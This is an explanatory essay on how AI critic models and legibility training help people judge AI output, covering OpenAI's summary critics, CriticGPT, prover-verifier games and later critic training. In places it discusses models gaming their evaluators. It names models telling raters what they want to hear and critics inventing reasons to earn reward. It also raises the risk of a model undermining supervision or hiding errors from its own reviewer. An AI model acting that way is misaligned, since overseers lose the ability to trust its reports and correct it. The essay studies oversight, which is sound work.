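# AI critic models and legibility training as evidence that AI can help people judge AI output

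## Why people need help judging AI output, and what was promised

AI critic models are language models trained to point out flaws in AI output, so that people judging that output miss fewer of them. Legibility training also aims to help people judge AI output, but it does so by training a model to write answers whose correctness a reader can easily check. Between June 2022 and July 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published three experiments with these methods. The first two were on critics, for summaries and then for computer code, and the third was on easily checked solutions to school maths problems. OpenAI presented the work as a step towards a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

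### How models learn from human judgement

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, so developers ask people to judge the output. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides RLHF into three connected processes: feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

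Collecting feedback is the simple part. Jan Leike, who until 2024 led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described it to 80,000 Hours as showing a person a bunch of samples and asking which one they prefer. The people paid to do this are called raters, and also labelers, contractors or trainers in OpenAI's papers.

The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score r, and in the usual version the developer fits the scores so that

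P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

An answer that raters nearly always choose therefore ends up with a much higher score than its rival. In the last stage, the original model (the "policy") writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this type, used roughly 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes. The reward model's predictions of human opinion drove the training in those episodes.

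All of this depends on what raters notice. Occasional random mistakes do limited harm, because they narrow the gap between the two answers' scores but leave the better answer ahead. A blind spot that raters share does more harm, because the reward model learns it too.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) includes an example of this danger. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code works out the full path of the requested file and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". The code is short, reads well, and passes the obvious tests, but it would also open a file in a folder named "/safedir-private", since that path starts with the same text. A rater who misses the flaw has no reason to mark the answer down. If most raters miss it, the reward model does not penalise flaws of this type, and if the flawed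 version looks a little cleaner than the safe one, training will favour it, even if the model has no intent to deceive anyone.

OpenAI described the problem in similar terms for years. In *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), it warned of models that learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people systematically overlook. Two months later, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), it called the reliance on accurate human evaluation a "fundamental limitation" of RLHF and added that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. By 2024, OpenAI was reporting that as ChatGPT improved, its mistakes became more subtle, which made the raters' job harder. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected that even seasoned experts would soon be unable to reliably assess models' output. They also thought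 that strong optimisation against systematic flaws in human judgement could produce dangerous behaviour.

### Using one model to help judge another

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. OpenAI's experiments concern one approach, assisted evaluation, in which a person still makes the judgment but has help from another AI output. OpenAI had tried forms of this before it trained critics. One project gave raters model-written chapter summaries to help them judge summaries of whole books, because a rater who has not read a book can hardly judge a summary of it.

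Three older proposals share the idea:

- In iterated amplification, a person tackles a hard question by delegating parts of it to copies of a model, and the developer trains a new model to imitate the combined result.
- In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a human judge, and each gains by exposing the other's errors.
- In recursive reward modelling, developers use RLHF to train assistants on evaluation chores that people can judge, then give those assistants to raters who face harder tasks. The procedure can repeat, with assistants helping to train better assistants.

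In August 2022 OpenAI said its main direction was based on recursive reward modelling. A critic is about the simplest assistant this approach could use.

The scheme works only if the help is easier to judge than the thing it helps with. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this as a key assumption in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, with the example that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. The file-opening function shows why this is plausible. Without help, a rater has to work out whether anything at all is wrong with the code. OpenAI's critic commented that the starts-with check is insecure because an attacker could give a directory a similar name. The rater can test that claim by making up such a name and running the function.

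Saunders and colleagues support the assumption with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, and most computer scientists believe that NP is larger. For example, the NP problem 3-SAT asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions. Finding such values may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set takes one pass down the list, and a critic can show that the set fails by naming one condition it breaks.

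In the analogy, which goes back to the 2018 proposal for debate, people play the part of computers restricted to polynomial time, and models have no such limit. What people can reliably train a model to do then depends on what they have to do themselves:

| What people do | What training encourages | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the task | Imitation of people | P |
| Judge answers, as in RLHF | Answers in which people find no flaw | NP and its mirror image, co-NP |
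| Judge critiques of answers | Answers that attract no critique people accept | The next level up, Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ |

The last row has a compact form. Write H(q, a, c) for "a person shown question q, answer a and critique c recognises c as valid". Training with critiques looks for an answer such that no valid critique of it exists:

∃a ∀c ¬H(q, a, c).

Models search through both the possible answers and the possible critiques, and the person only evaluates H. If a second assistant criticises the critiques, the formula gains another layer and the method reaches another level. Debates of unrestricted length correspond to a still larger class of problems, PSPACE.

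The mathematics is sound, but it assumes a critic that finds and reports any flaw there is, and a person who never errs about H. Neither assumption follows from complexity theory. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the second may fail, writing that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor answer.

Leike defends the principle that "evaluation is easier than generation" on much broader grounds. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. His most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and a set of four reviews takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure somewhat overstates the reviewers' reliability, because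 two committees deciding at random would agree about 62% of the time at a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions, and committees can also agree and both be wrong. Leike called the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive for alignment research, and listed exceptions to the principle, including work that an adversary has built to resist checking.

### The three demonstrations

OpenAI announced the first experiment on 13 June 2022. William Saunders, Catherine Yeh and Jeff Wu led it, and Leike was a co-author. Their models summarized one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and also critiqued such summaries. In one example, a story is about a quiet king named Steve, and the summary places it in a medieval kingdom. Steve is the hero of Minecraft, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. Raters then looked for flaws in summaries, either with or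 without such critiques.

The second came two years later, on 27 June 2024. Nat McAleese, Rai (Michael) Pokorny and three colleagues, again with Leike, trained a version of GPT-4 to find bugs in code and named it CriticGPT. Saunders and colleagues had collected a dataset of human-written critiques and trained their critics to imitate them. McAleese and colleagues used RLHF, mostly on requests and answers that OpenAI's raters had handled in training ChatGPT.

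Three weeks later, on 17 July, OpenAI published *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), which lists Yining Chen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner as authors and Leike and McAleese among the contributors. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much weaker model, the verifier, scores whether they are correct. The researchers reward the prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, hoping that if a weak model can check a solution, a person can too. People take part only at the end, when they read the finished solutions without a critique.

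A critic leaves the answer unchanged and adds a second text that the rater also has to judge, whereas legibility training changes the answer itself.

None of this work had yet carried out the full process of recursive reward modelling, in which models are trained on human judgements made with AI help. Saunders and colleagues left training the summarising model on assisted judgements as a next step, and in June 2024 OpenAI was only "beginning the work" of bringing critics into its regular rating process. The critic experiments tested whether people judge better with help. They did not test whether training a model on those better judgements makes it more trustworthy, which the strategy depends on.

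### What OpenAI hoped for and what it conceded

In its 2022 announcement, OpenAI called this kind of assistance "an important pillar of our alignment strategy". In the long run it wanted assistants that people could trust to "take on all of the cognitive labor needed for evaluation", leaving people to say what they prefer. This is much more ambitious than a tool that points at a suspicious line. Someone who hands over all the cognitive labour has no independent check left on the assistant, so the plan depends mostly on whether the assistant deserves that trust.

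The same announcement acknowledged that the experiment was far from that goal. OpenAI wrote that summarising one aspect of a short text is not difficult, and that people understand the task well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The models were no better at it than people. The company also reported signs that its models could detect problems that they did not describe. In their paper, Saunders and colleagues added that they had no objective way to establish which summaries and critiques were good, because they relied on raters who make mistakes. They warned that positive results on an easy task might not carry over to harder ones, and offered theirs as a proof of concept.

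By August the critics were part of a larger OpenAI plan with three pillars: training AI with human feedback, training AI to assist human evaluation, and training AI to do alignment research. The second pillar supports the third, because if AI systems produce the research, human researchers spend their time reviewing it. OpenAI believed that reviewing alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with assistance. Leike, one of the plan's three authors, had argued for assisted feedback since March of that year in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In a December essay there, he wrote that the summary result had raised his optimism about recursive reward modelling "a lot", because he had not expected such useful help from a model that was not superhuman, on a task that people do not find hard.

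He also offered two less flattering explanations. The raters may not have been very careful, or even models that are not very smart may be good at noticing random flaws. Either would make the result easier to obtain and weaker as evidence about hard tasks, where careful experts miss things because they lack knowledge. Leike described the work of that period as playing on "easy mode", where failure would be a bad sign but success might not last. He did not expect recursive reward modelling to scale indefinitely, but thought it only needed to scale far enough for people to supervise a great deal of alignment research.

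OpenAI's plan listed further limitations. Using an AI assistant to help people judge output could amplify even subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. The hardest parts of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal. Even the least capable models that could help with alignment research might be too dangerous to use unless they were properly aligned first, in which case the plan would offer little help.

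OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company and its chief scientist. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and have it do much of the remaining work. The first step in the plan was assisted evaluation, which would provide a training signal on tasks that people find hard to judge.

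This promise also came with caveats. OpenAI said that it had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, that people would not be able to supervise such systems reliably, and that success was not guaranteed. In a footnote, it mentioned other assumptions that might fail, including that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

The strategy's promise has a modest version and an ambitious one, and the announcements do not always distinguish them. The modest version requires people with AI assistants to judge research done by roughly human-level AI systems in a field the judges know well. In the ambitious version, they must judge work that no person could have produced. Evidence from summaries and school maths bears more directly on the modest version.

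Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the Superalignment team that month, less than a year into the four-year programme and before the team's 2024 results were published. The CriticGPT paper came out six weeks later. McAleese and colleagues credit the "superalignment scalable oversight team" in a footnote, and a second footnote marks Leike's contribution as work done while at OpenAI. Neither of OpenAI's 2024 announcements mentions the team. Leike went to Anthropic, a rival developer, where he now leads the Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

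OpenAI called CriticGPT a step towards evaluating "outputs from advanced AI systems" that people find difficult to rate without better tools, but it listed four limits. The answers in the experiment were short, whereas future AI agents will do long and complex tasks. Critics report problems that do not exist, and these sometimes lead raters into mistakes. The work dealt with errors that a critic can point to in one place, while real errors can spread across an answer. Finally, some tasks may be so complex that even an expert with a model's help cannot evaluate them correctly. This last limit bears directly on the claim that AI can help people judge AI output, because it means that such help may not be enough for some tasks, and OpenAI left open how complex those tasks would have to be.

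In its July announcement, OpenAI went further and argued that the method relies less on human judgements of what is legible, because a weaker model takes the reader's place during training. It called this "particularly relevant" to aligning future superintelligent systems without direct human oversight. It conceded that the researchers had tried only one dataset and that the method still needs ground truth, a known right answer for each problem. Such answers exist for school maths but generally not for the work for which people will most need help.

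In January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, assessed newer methods in *Alignment is not solved*. He was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been, mainly because simple interventions had made current models behave much better. He still called this "easy mode" because people could read and understand what the models produced. Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused for a good part of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear standard of correctness, but it had made little progress on them, and Leike did not really know why.

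## How critic models are trained

Writing a critique is itself a task without a clear standard of correctness. Two careful reviewers can write quite different comments on the same program, so anyone who trains a critic has to decide what counts as a good critique. OpenAI trained its 2022 critics to imitate critiques written by people. For CriticGPT, the researchers paid people to hide bugs in code, which gave raters a known flaw to look for when they compared critiques. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly relied on test suites and other models to judge critiques.

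### Imitating people's critiques

Saunders and colleagues started with short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news). For each passage, raters wrote one to eight questions that each asked for a summary of one aspect of the text, and answered them in a paragraph or less. They usually included a question about a topic the passage did not cover, for which the right answer was empty. This produced over 6,000 questions on over 2,000 passages, and the researchers trained a first model to answer such questions.

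Raters then read that model's answers, gave each a score from 1 to 7, and wrote critiques in rough order of severity. Each critique had to make one specific point, so "This answer could be better" was too vague. For much of the data, raters also revised the answer after each critique to fix the flaw it described. The researchers required at least one critique for any score below 7 and recorded answers with no critiques as free of flaws. In the last round, raters read 8 to 16 model-written critiques of each answer and marked which were valid and helpful. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on all the examples collected so far.

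The final model could do five jobs:

| Job | What the model writes | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A summary of the aspect in question | 6,235 |
| Judge the answer | Yes or no: does it contain a flaw? | 31,279 |
| Critique the answer | A comment on one flaw | 15,277 |
| Judge the critique | Yes or no: is it valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
| Revise the answer | A better summary | 14,323 |

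The researchers left the critique out of half of the revision examples so that the model also learned to improve an answer without one. They added a larger number of examples from older question-answering and summarising tasks.

The training method was plain imitation. Let x be everything that the model reads (for a critique, the passage, the question and the answer) and let h₁, h₂, … be the words or word fragments of the rater's reply. Training adjusts the model to reduce

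L = −Σₜ log p(hₜ | x, h₁, …, hₜ₋₁),

which makes the rater's reply more probable. The sum covers only the part that a person wrote. In a critique example it leaves out the faulty summary, so the model learns to write the comment without also learning to write the mistake.

The researchers combined the flaw judgement and the critique in one example, in which the model writes "Yes" and then the critique. This gave them a score for whether an answer has a flaw, Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]). It also let them force a critique of any answer, even a perfect one, by supplying the "Yes" themselves. They could then generate several critiques and pick the one the model scored as most helpful, with helpfulness scored in the same way.

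One network did all five jobs. This matters for oversight because a strong summariser could make errors that only an equally capable reader would notice, and a separate, weaker critic would miss them. Joint training leaves "no capability asymmetry" between the two, according to Saunders and colleagues, who expected the critic to be able to detect any mistake that the summariser could detect. The critic also improves whenever the summariser does, without extra work.

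That expectation has a limit, because a network that lacks some fact will lack it as both writer and critic.

Imitation training also gives a model no more credit for a serious critique than for a trivial one, because the loss measures how closely the model reproduces a rater's words. The model learns to raise the sorts of objections that raters raised, at roughly the same rate. Training doesn't reward it for finding a flaw that every rater missed, which is the main thing people would want from a critic on a hard task.

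For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained separate models on four synthetic tasks for which a program can write perfect critiques. One problem in the addition task is 505,579 + 900,050. If the model's answer is 1,505,629, the correct critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. These models were trained on 100,000 problems, 100,000 flaw judgements and 50,000 critiques, all produced without a rater.

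### Inserting bugs on purpose

McAleese and colleagues used RLHF because they wanted critics that could do better than imitate. From the ChatGPT data they kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and the critics reviewed only the largest block of code in each. In the simplest version of the method, raters would read several critiques of such an answer and rank them. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons why this works badly:

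- Style affects preferences, so a critique can win because it reads well.
- Raters may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims.
- Raters may not notice that a critique has missed something important.
- Many answers have no severe flaw, so critiques of them teach the critic little.

In a process called tampering, a rater edited ChatGPT's code to introduce a subtle bug, then explained the bug in writing as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. The rater also had to check that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This requirement suits the next step, in which raters compare critiques, because they learn most when some critiques mention the bug and others do not.

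The researchers did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They replaced the critic twice during the months of data collection, so raters wrote many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT. They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from untouched code, to check that tampering left no obvious traces, and small models struggled. The token counts in the paper imply that the training data included roughly 7,300 human-written critiques, about half as many as in 2022.

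The rest of the process resembled the training of ChatGPT:

1. The critic wrote several critiques of the altered code.
2. The rater who had inserted the bug compared three of these critiques with a fourth, made from their own explanation of the bug. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug, and how good it was overall.
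3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. They trained the critic with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model learned from the overall ranking, not directly from the question about the bug. A known bug improves that ranking because the rater can easily see which critiques found it. Pairs of raters agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary low-rated code was better, and agreed more when the code contained an inserted bug. An inserted bug doesn't make a critique's other claims any easier to check. Raters also tended to score their own explanations higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally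 preferred the model's critique to their own.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics "severely under-performed", both on inserted bugs and on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had caught. The researchers suspect that low agreement between raters produced a poor reward model. GPT-4 replaced human raters in these evaluations, and the gap was large enough that the researchers did not pay people to confirm it. The finding is limited to the amount of computing power they used.

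One drawback of tampering is that people who set out to hide a bug make different mistakes from a language model. CriticGPT learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to do the tampering, since their bugs might look more like the errors models make.

To measure the effect of the training, the researchers repeated it on GPT-4-type models of several sizes and recorded how often each missed an inserted bug. Ordinary ChatGPT models, when asked for a critique, also missed fewer bugs as they got larger. Extending that trend, the researchers estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT. (Pretraining is the initial, most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) They call this extrapolation naive. It also covers only inserted bugs, the type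 CriticGPT was trained on, so the advantage on natural errors could be much smaller. On natural errors, CriticGPT caught more bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

### Searching for a fuller critique

Reinforcement learning led CriticGPT to write short, mostly accurate critiques that left out real problems. The researchers therefore added Force Sampling Beam Search, a search procedure that runs whenever the critic reviews code and requires no further training.

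A CriticGPT critique consists of "highlights", which are quotations from the code, each followed by a comment on what is wrong there. The search uses this format to make the model continue when it would otherwise stop:

1. Start the critique with the marker that opens a highlight, so that the model has to quote some piece of the code. Sample four different continuations.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
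3. Delete the end-of-text marker from each of these, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Add another opening marker, which forces a further comment, and sample four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two again and repeat, for four rounds in total.
5. Look back over every critique from every round and choose the one with the highest value of

   reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

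The first round yields 4 critiques. Each of the other three rounds extends two critiques in four ways and yields 8. In the paper's notation, with n = 4 samples, k = 2 survivors and d = 4 rounds, the total is

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28.

The length modifier sets how much each highlight adds to a critique's total score. For example, a critique with two highlights might have a reward-model score of 2.0 and one with four highlights a score of 1.4, perhaps because one of its comments is doubtful. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.8, so the search returns the shorter critique, but with a modifier of 0.5, they are 3.0 and 3.4, so it returns the longer one. The developer can therefore adjust the balance between missed bugs and false alarms without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT's critiques an average of two,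 three, four or five highlights. Unless they state otherwise, their results for CriticGPT use the setting that averaged four.

### The file-path example

The "/safedir" function also shows where a good critique can fall short. McAleese and colleagues took the task from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), an experiment in which people, mostly students, wrote programs with or without an AI assistant. On this task, 12% of those with an assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without. The assistant often suggested checking whether the path starts with "/safedir".

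GPT-4's solution, as OpenAI published it, does slightly better, because it first converts the request into a full path. In simplified form:

```
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    refuse
```

The conversion defeats the best-known trick, which is to put ".." in the path. Since ".." means "go up one folder", "/safedir/../etc/passwd" refers to the system file "/etc/passwd". The `abspath` function converts the first path to the second, and the check then refuses the request.

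The `startswith` test still accepts "/safedir2/notes.txt", which is in a different folder with a similar name, because the path begins with "/safedir". An attacker can also use a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. If "/safedir/link" points to "/etc/passwd", its path looks safe, but opening it opens the system file.

CriticGPT's comment on the test warns about both tricks and recommends `os.path.commonpath` "or a more robust method of path containment". According to the Python documentation's *os.path* page, `commonpath` finds the longest path that several paths share, working with whole folder names. For "/safedir2/notes.txt" and "/safedir" the shared path is just "/", so a test that requires it to be "/safedir" refuses the request. The results for four requests are:

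| Request | Is the file really inside? | Original test | Test with `commonpath` |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Yes | Opens | Opens |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| /safedir2/notes.txt | No | Opens | Refuses |
| /safedir/link, pointing to /etc/passwd | No | Opens | Opens |

The last row shows that the recommended function fixes only one of the two security holes that CriticGPT identified. Fixing the other requires `realpath`, which, unlike `abspath`, replaces symbolic links with the files they point to. A rater scoring the code can ignore this because the comment is right that the code is unsafe, but a programmer who made only the suggested change would still have a vulnerable program.

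CriticGPT also objected that the function opens files only for reading and that it prints error messages which might reveal internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critique overstates how serious these points are.

### Critic training since 2025

It is slow to have experienced, paid programmers insert bugs and rank critiques, so later researchers looked for rewards that a computer can calculate. For code, one option is to check whether a critique leads to a working program. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a critic comment on a program and a fixed second model revise it, then ran the revised program against a set of tests. The critic earned a reward of 1 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise. For each program, they sampled a group of critiques and reinforced those that scored above the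 group's average.

Before this stage, they trained the critic to imitate critiques that a model had written after seeing the test results, so their experiment also compares the two kinds of training. On a set of competitive programming problems, the second model solved 7.88% without any critique. With the critic trained only by imitation, it solved 8.36%, because revisions based on the critic's comments fixed 3.52% of the programs but broke another 3.03%. After the critic's reinforcement learning, revisions fixed 4.73% and broke 0.85%, raising the total to 11.76%. Three rounds of critique and revision raised it to 15.15%.

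A critic that helps a model repair code may still be a poor guide for a person who has to decide whether the code is right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in school maths. Rewarding the critic only for a correct answer after revision made it too conservative, and it encouraged the other model to keep its answers, including wrong ones. Adding a larger reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one made the critic too aggressive, and it led the model to change correct answers to wrong ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right or wrong answers, but worse at recognising the other kind.

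Splitting the training into two stages solved this problem. In the first stage, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict on the original answer. In the second, it keeps that reward, earns another for successful revisions, and is penalized for drifting far from the first-stage model. For a rater, the verdict is the more important part of the critique, and rewarding revisions does not reliably train it.

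Both methods need tests or known answers during training. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a method for writing tasks that have neither. A critique earns credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model follows it, and the aspect it targeted improves. Training alternates between the critic and the writing model so that the critiques continue to suit what the writing model can do. The main difficulty with this method is establishing that a weakness is real, a problem that tampering solved by inserting a weakness deliberately.

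Other researchers have automated the tampering, much as McAleese and colleagues had suggested. In *SPC* (2025), one model rewrites a step in a correct solution to make it wrong, and a critic has to find the error. To confirm that the new step is wrong, a third model finishes the solution many times from each version of the step. The pair goes into the training data if the success rate is at least 75% from the original step and 0% from the altered one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a similar contest with a model that scores each step of a solution, so that the inserted errors become subtler as the scoring model gets better at detecting them. These contests can produce far more errors than paid raters could. They suit problems with an answer to check against, because the success rate has no clear meaning without one.

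Mathematical proofs are a harder case, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for proofs at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs: 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The critic, which they call a verifier, reads a proof, lists its problems and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the critic's reward is

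R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A critic can earn this reward in full even if its reasons are false. Suppose a proof fails because of an error in its third step, so that s = 0. A critic that gives a score of 0 but invents an error in the fifth step still receives the full reward. Training could therefore produce a critic that scores accurately but invents its reasons, which would mislead anyone who relies on them.

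Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier. Experts judged a set of the critic's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from them to check whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Its verdict, R_meta, then became a factor in the critic's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format checks only that the output has the required layout. Because the terms multiply, an invented flaw can now reduce the reward to zero even when the score is right. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, though, and the critic had just trained to satisfy it. Some of the gain may therefore reflect the meta-verifier's tastes rather than better analysis.

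The team then used the critic to train a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. The proof counts for 0.76 of the reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. A wrong proof can still earn 0.24 if the model accurately describes its flaws, but it earns nothing if the model claims it is perfect. The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts confirmed the proofs.

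As the proofs improved, experts took longer to find the errors in them, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The critic analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof is labelled correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. The procedure fails when the critic misses an error in every analysis. The proof then enters the next round of training labelled as correct, and the critic learns to accept errors of that type.

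Later projects also check the critic's reasons. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) does this for critics of images, to discourage made-up justifications. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does it to train a critic for university-level proofs on about 2,000 expert annotations. The data contained too many flawed proofs, which would have taught the critic to reject almost everything. The researchers therefore had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs, following the experts' suggestions, and used the repaired versions as examples of correct work. Their system accepts a proof only if it is judged correct in all eight separate readings.

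Kong and colleagues also tested general-purpose models from the first half of 2026 on 888 proofs that experts had examined. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 accepted about 62% of the flawed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best overall, but it rejected a flawed proof for the right reasons only 56% of the time. The researchers had deliberately kept proofs on which an AI judge gave conflicting verdicts, so the failure rate on typical proofs would be lower. The models' rate of correct rejections fell by an average of 12 percentage points when the reasons also had to be right, which suggests that the loophole Shao and colleagues worried about is common in practice.

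OpenAI has since built a successor to CriticGPT, a code reviewer inside its programming tool, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read a project's whole codebase and run the code. OpenAI trained it to raise fewer false alarms, even though this means it misses some bugs. The company keeps the reviewer separate from the automated checks it uses as a reward when training models to write code. Those checks can be oversensitive without much harm, but programmers would soon ignore a reviewer that raised too many false alarms.

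As in 2022, the writer and the critic are the same underlying model, so both should improve together. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the model might also learn to avoid its own checks, and they have no clean way to measure whether that is happening. Instead, they compare how often programmers change their code in response to the reviewer's comments. Programmers made changes after 46% of comments on code that Codex wrote and 53% of comments on code that people wrote. The company takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains about equally effective on both. But the comparison covers only the comments that the reviewer made, so it would not detect errors that the model had learned to hide from its own review.

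## How many more flaws raters found with a critic's help

In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI measured how much a critic helps raters by giving one to some raters but not to others and comparing what the two groups wrote. This is a more direct measure than how often programmers change their code after a reviewer's comment.

### Eight critiques beside each summary

Saunders and colleagues showed raters a question about a passage and a summary that answered the question, and asked for as many different critiques of the summary as they could think of. The researchers used passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (words or word fragments), longer than those in the training data, because they wanted to see a larger effect from the help. Raters had no time limit and could read as little of the passage as they needed, but they had to take long enough to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time.

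Each question had three summaries. The critic model wrote one, a rater wrote an honest one, and the same rater wrote a misleading one with a hard-to-spot flaw. For each summary, one rater worked alone and another saw eight critiques from the model. This made six conditions per question, each assigned to a different rater who had not seen the passage before.

The researchers removed duplicates from the eight critiques, sorted the rest by the model's own helpfulness score, and displayed the scores. A rater could click a button to adopt a critique and then edit it. Raters also scored the summary from 1 to 7 and gave each critique a severity and a category.

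With a critic's help, raters found about 50% more critiques, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. Unassisted raters criticised 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6, while assisted raters criticised 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Minor criticisms and complaints about omissions increased most. Serious criticisms and factual corrections also increased, but by less.

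Most of the critiques that assisted raters submitted came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote, but their total was only about 50% higher than that of unassisted raters, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own. The critic therefore increased the total but also replaced some of the raters' own searching.

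An earlier test in the same project varied the number of critiques on offer:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per summary | Critiques found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

The first four critiques added 0.32 to the count of reported flaws, and the next four added another 0.25, without clearly taking raters more time. The count therefore depends heavily on how many critiques a rater sees, which makes it a poor measure of judgement.

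Raters found individual critiques by the model helpful substantially less often than critiques by people. The model's critiques were still useful because a rater who sees eight of them can discard the bad ones. The critic had also learned from this same pool of raters, and Saunders and colleagues describe the experiment as using models to make their raters more careful. A model can do that by pointing out flaws that other raters would have found, even if it adds no new ones.

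### Flaws planted in advance

A rater who accepts a critique reports one more flaw and lowers the score, even if the critique is false. More reported flaws and lower scores could therefore mean either that the critic helped raters or that it misled them.

The misleading summaries offer a way to tell these apart. Their writers knew what was wrong with them and wrote it down, usually as a single critique. They later checked whether the reviewers had found that flaw, and judged whether the reviewers' other critiques were valid. In one case, the question was what happened to someone called Yafa in the winter of 1990. According to the misleading summary, Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's mother. The critic objected that they had taken the father, which was correct. (The unassisted reviewer caught this one as well.)

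Planted flaws provide the clearest test in the experiment because the correct answer is known before anyone reviews the summary. A reviewer gets credit only for finding the planted flaw, so a persuasive but false critique doesn't count.

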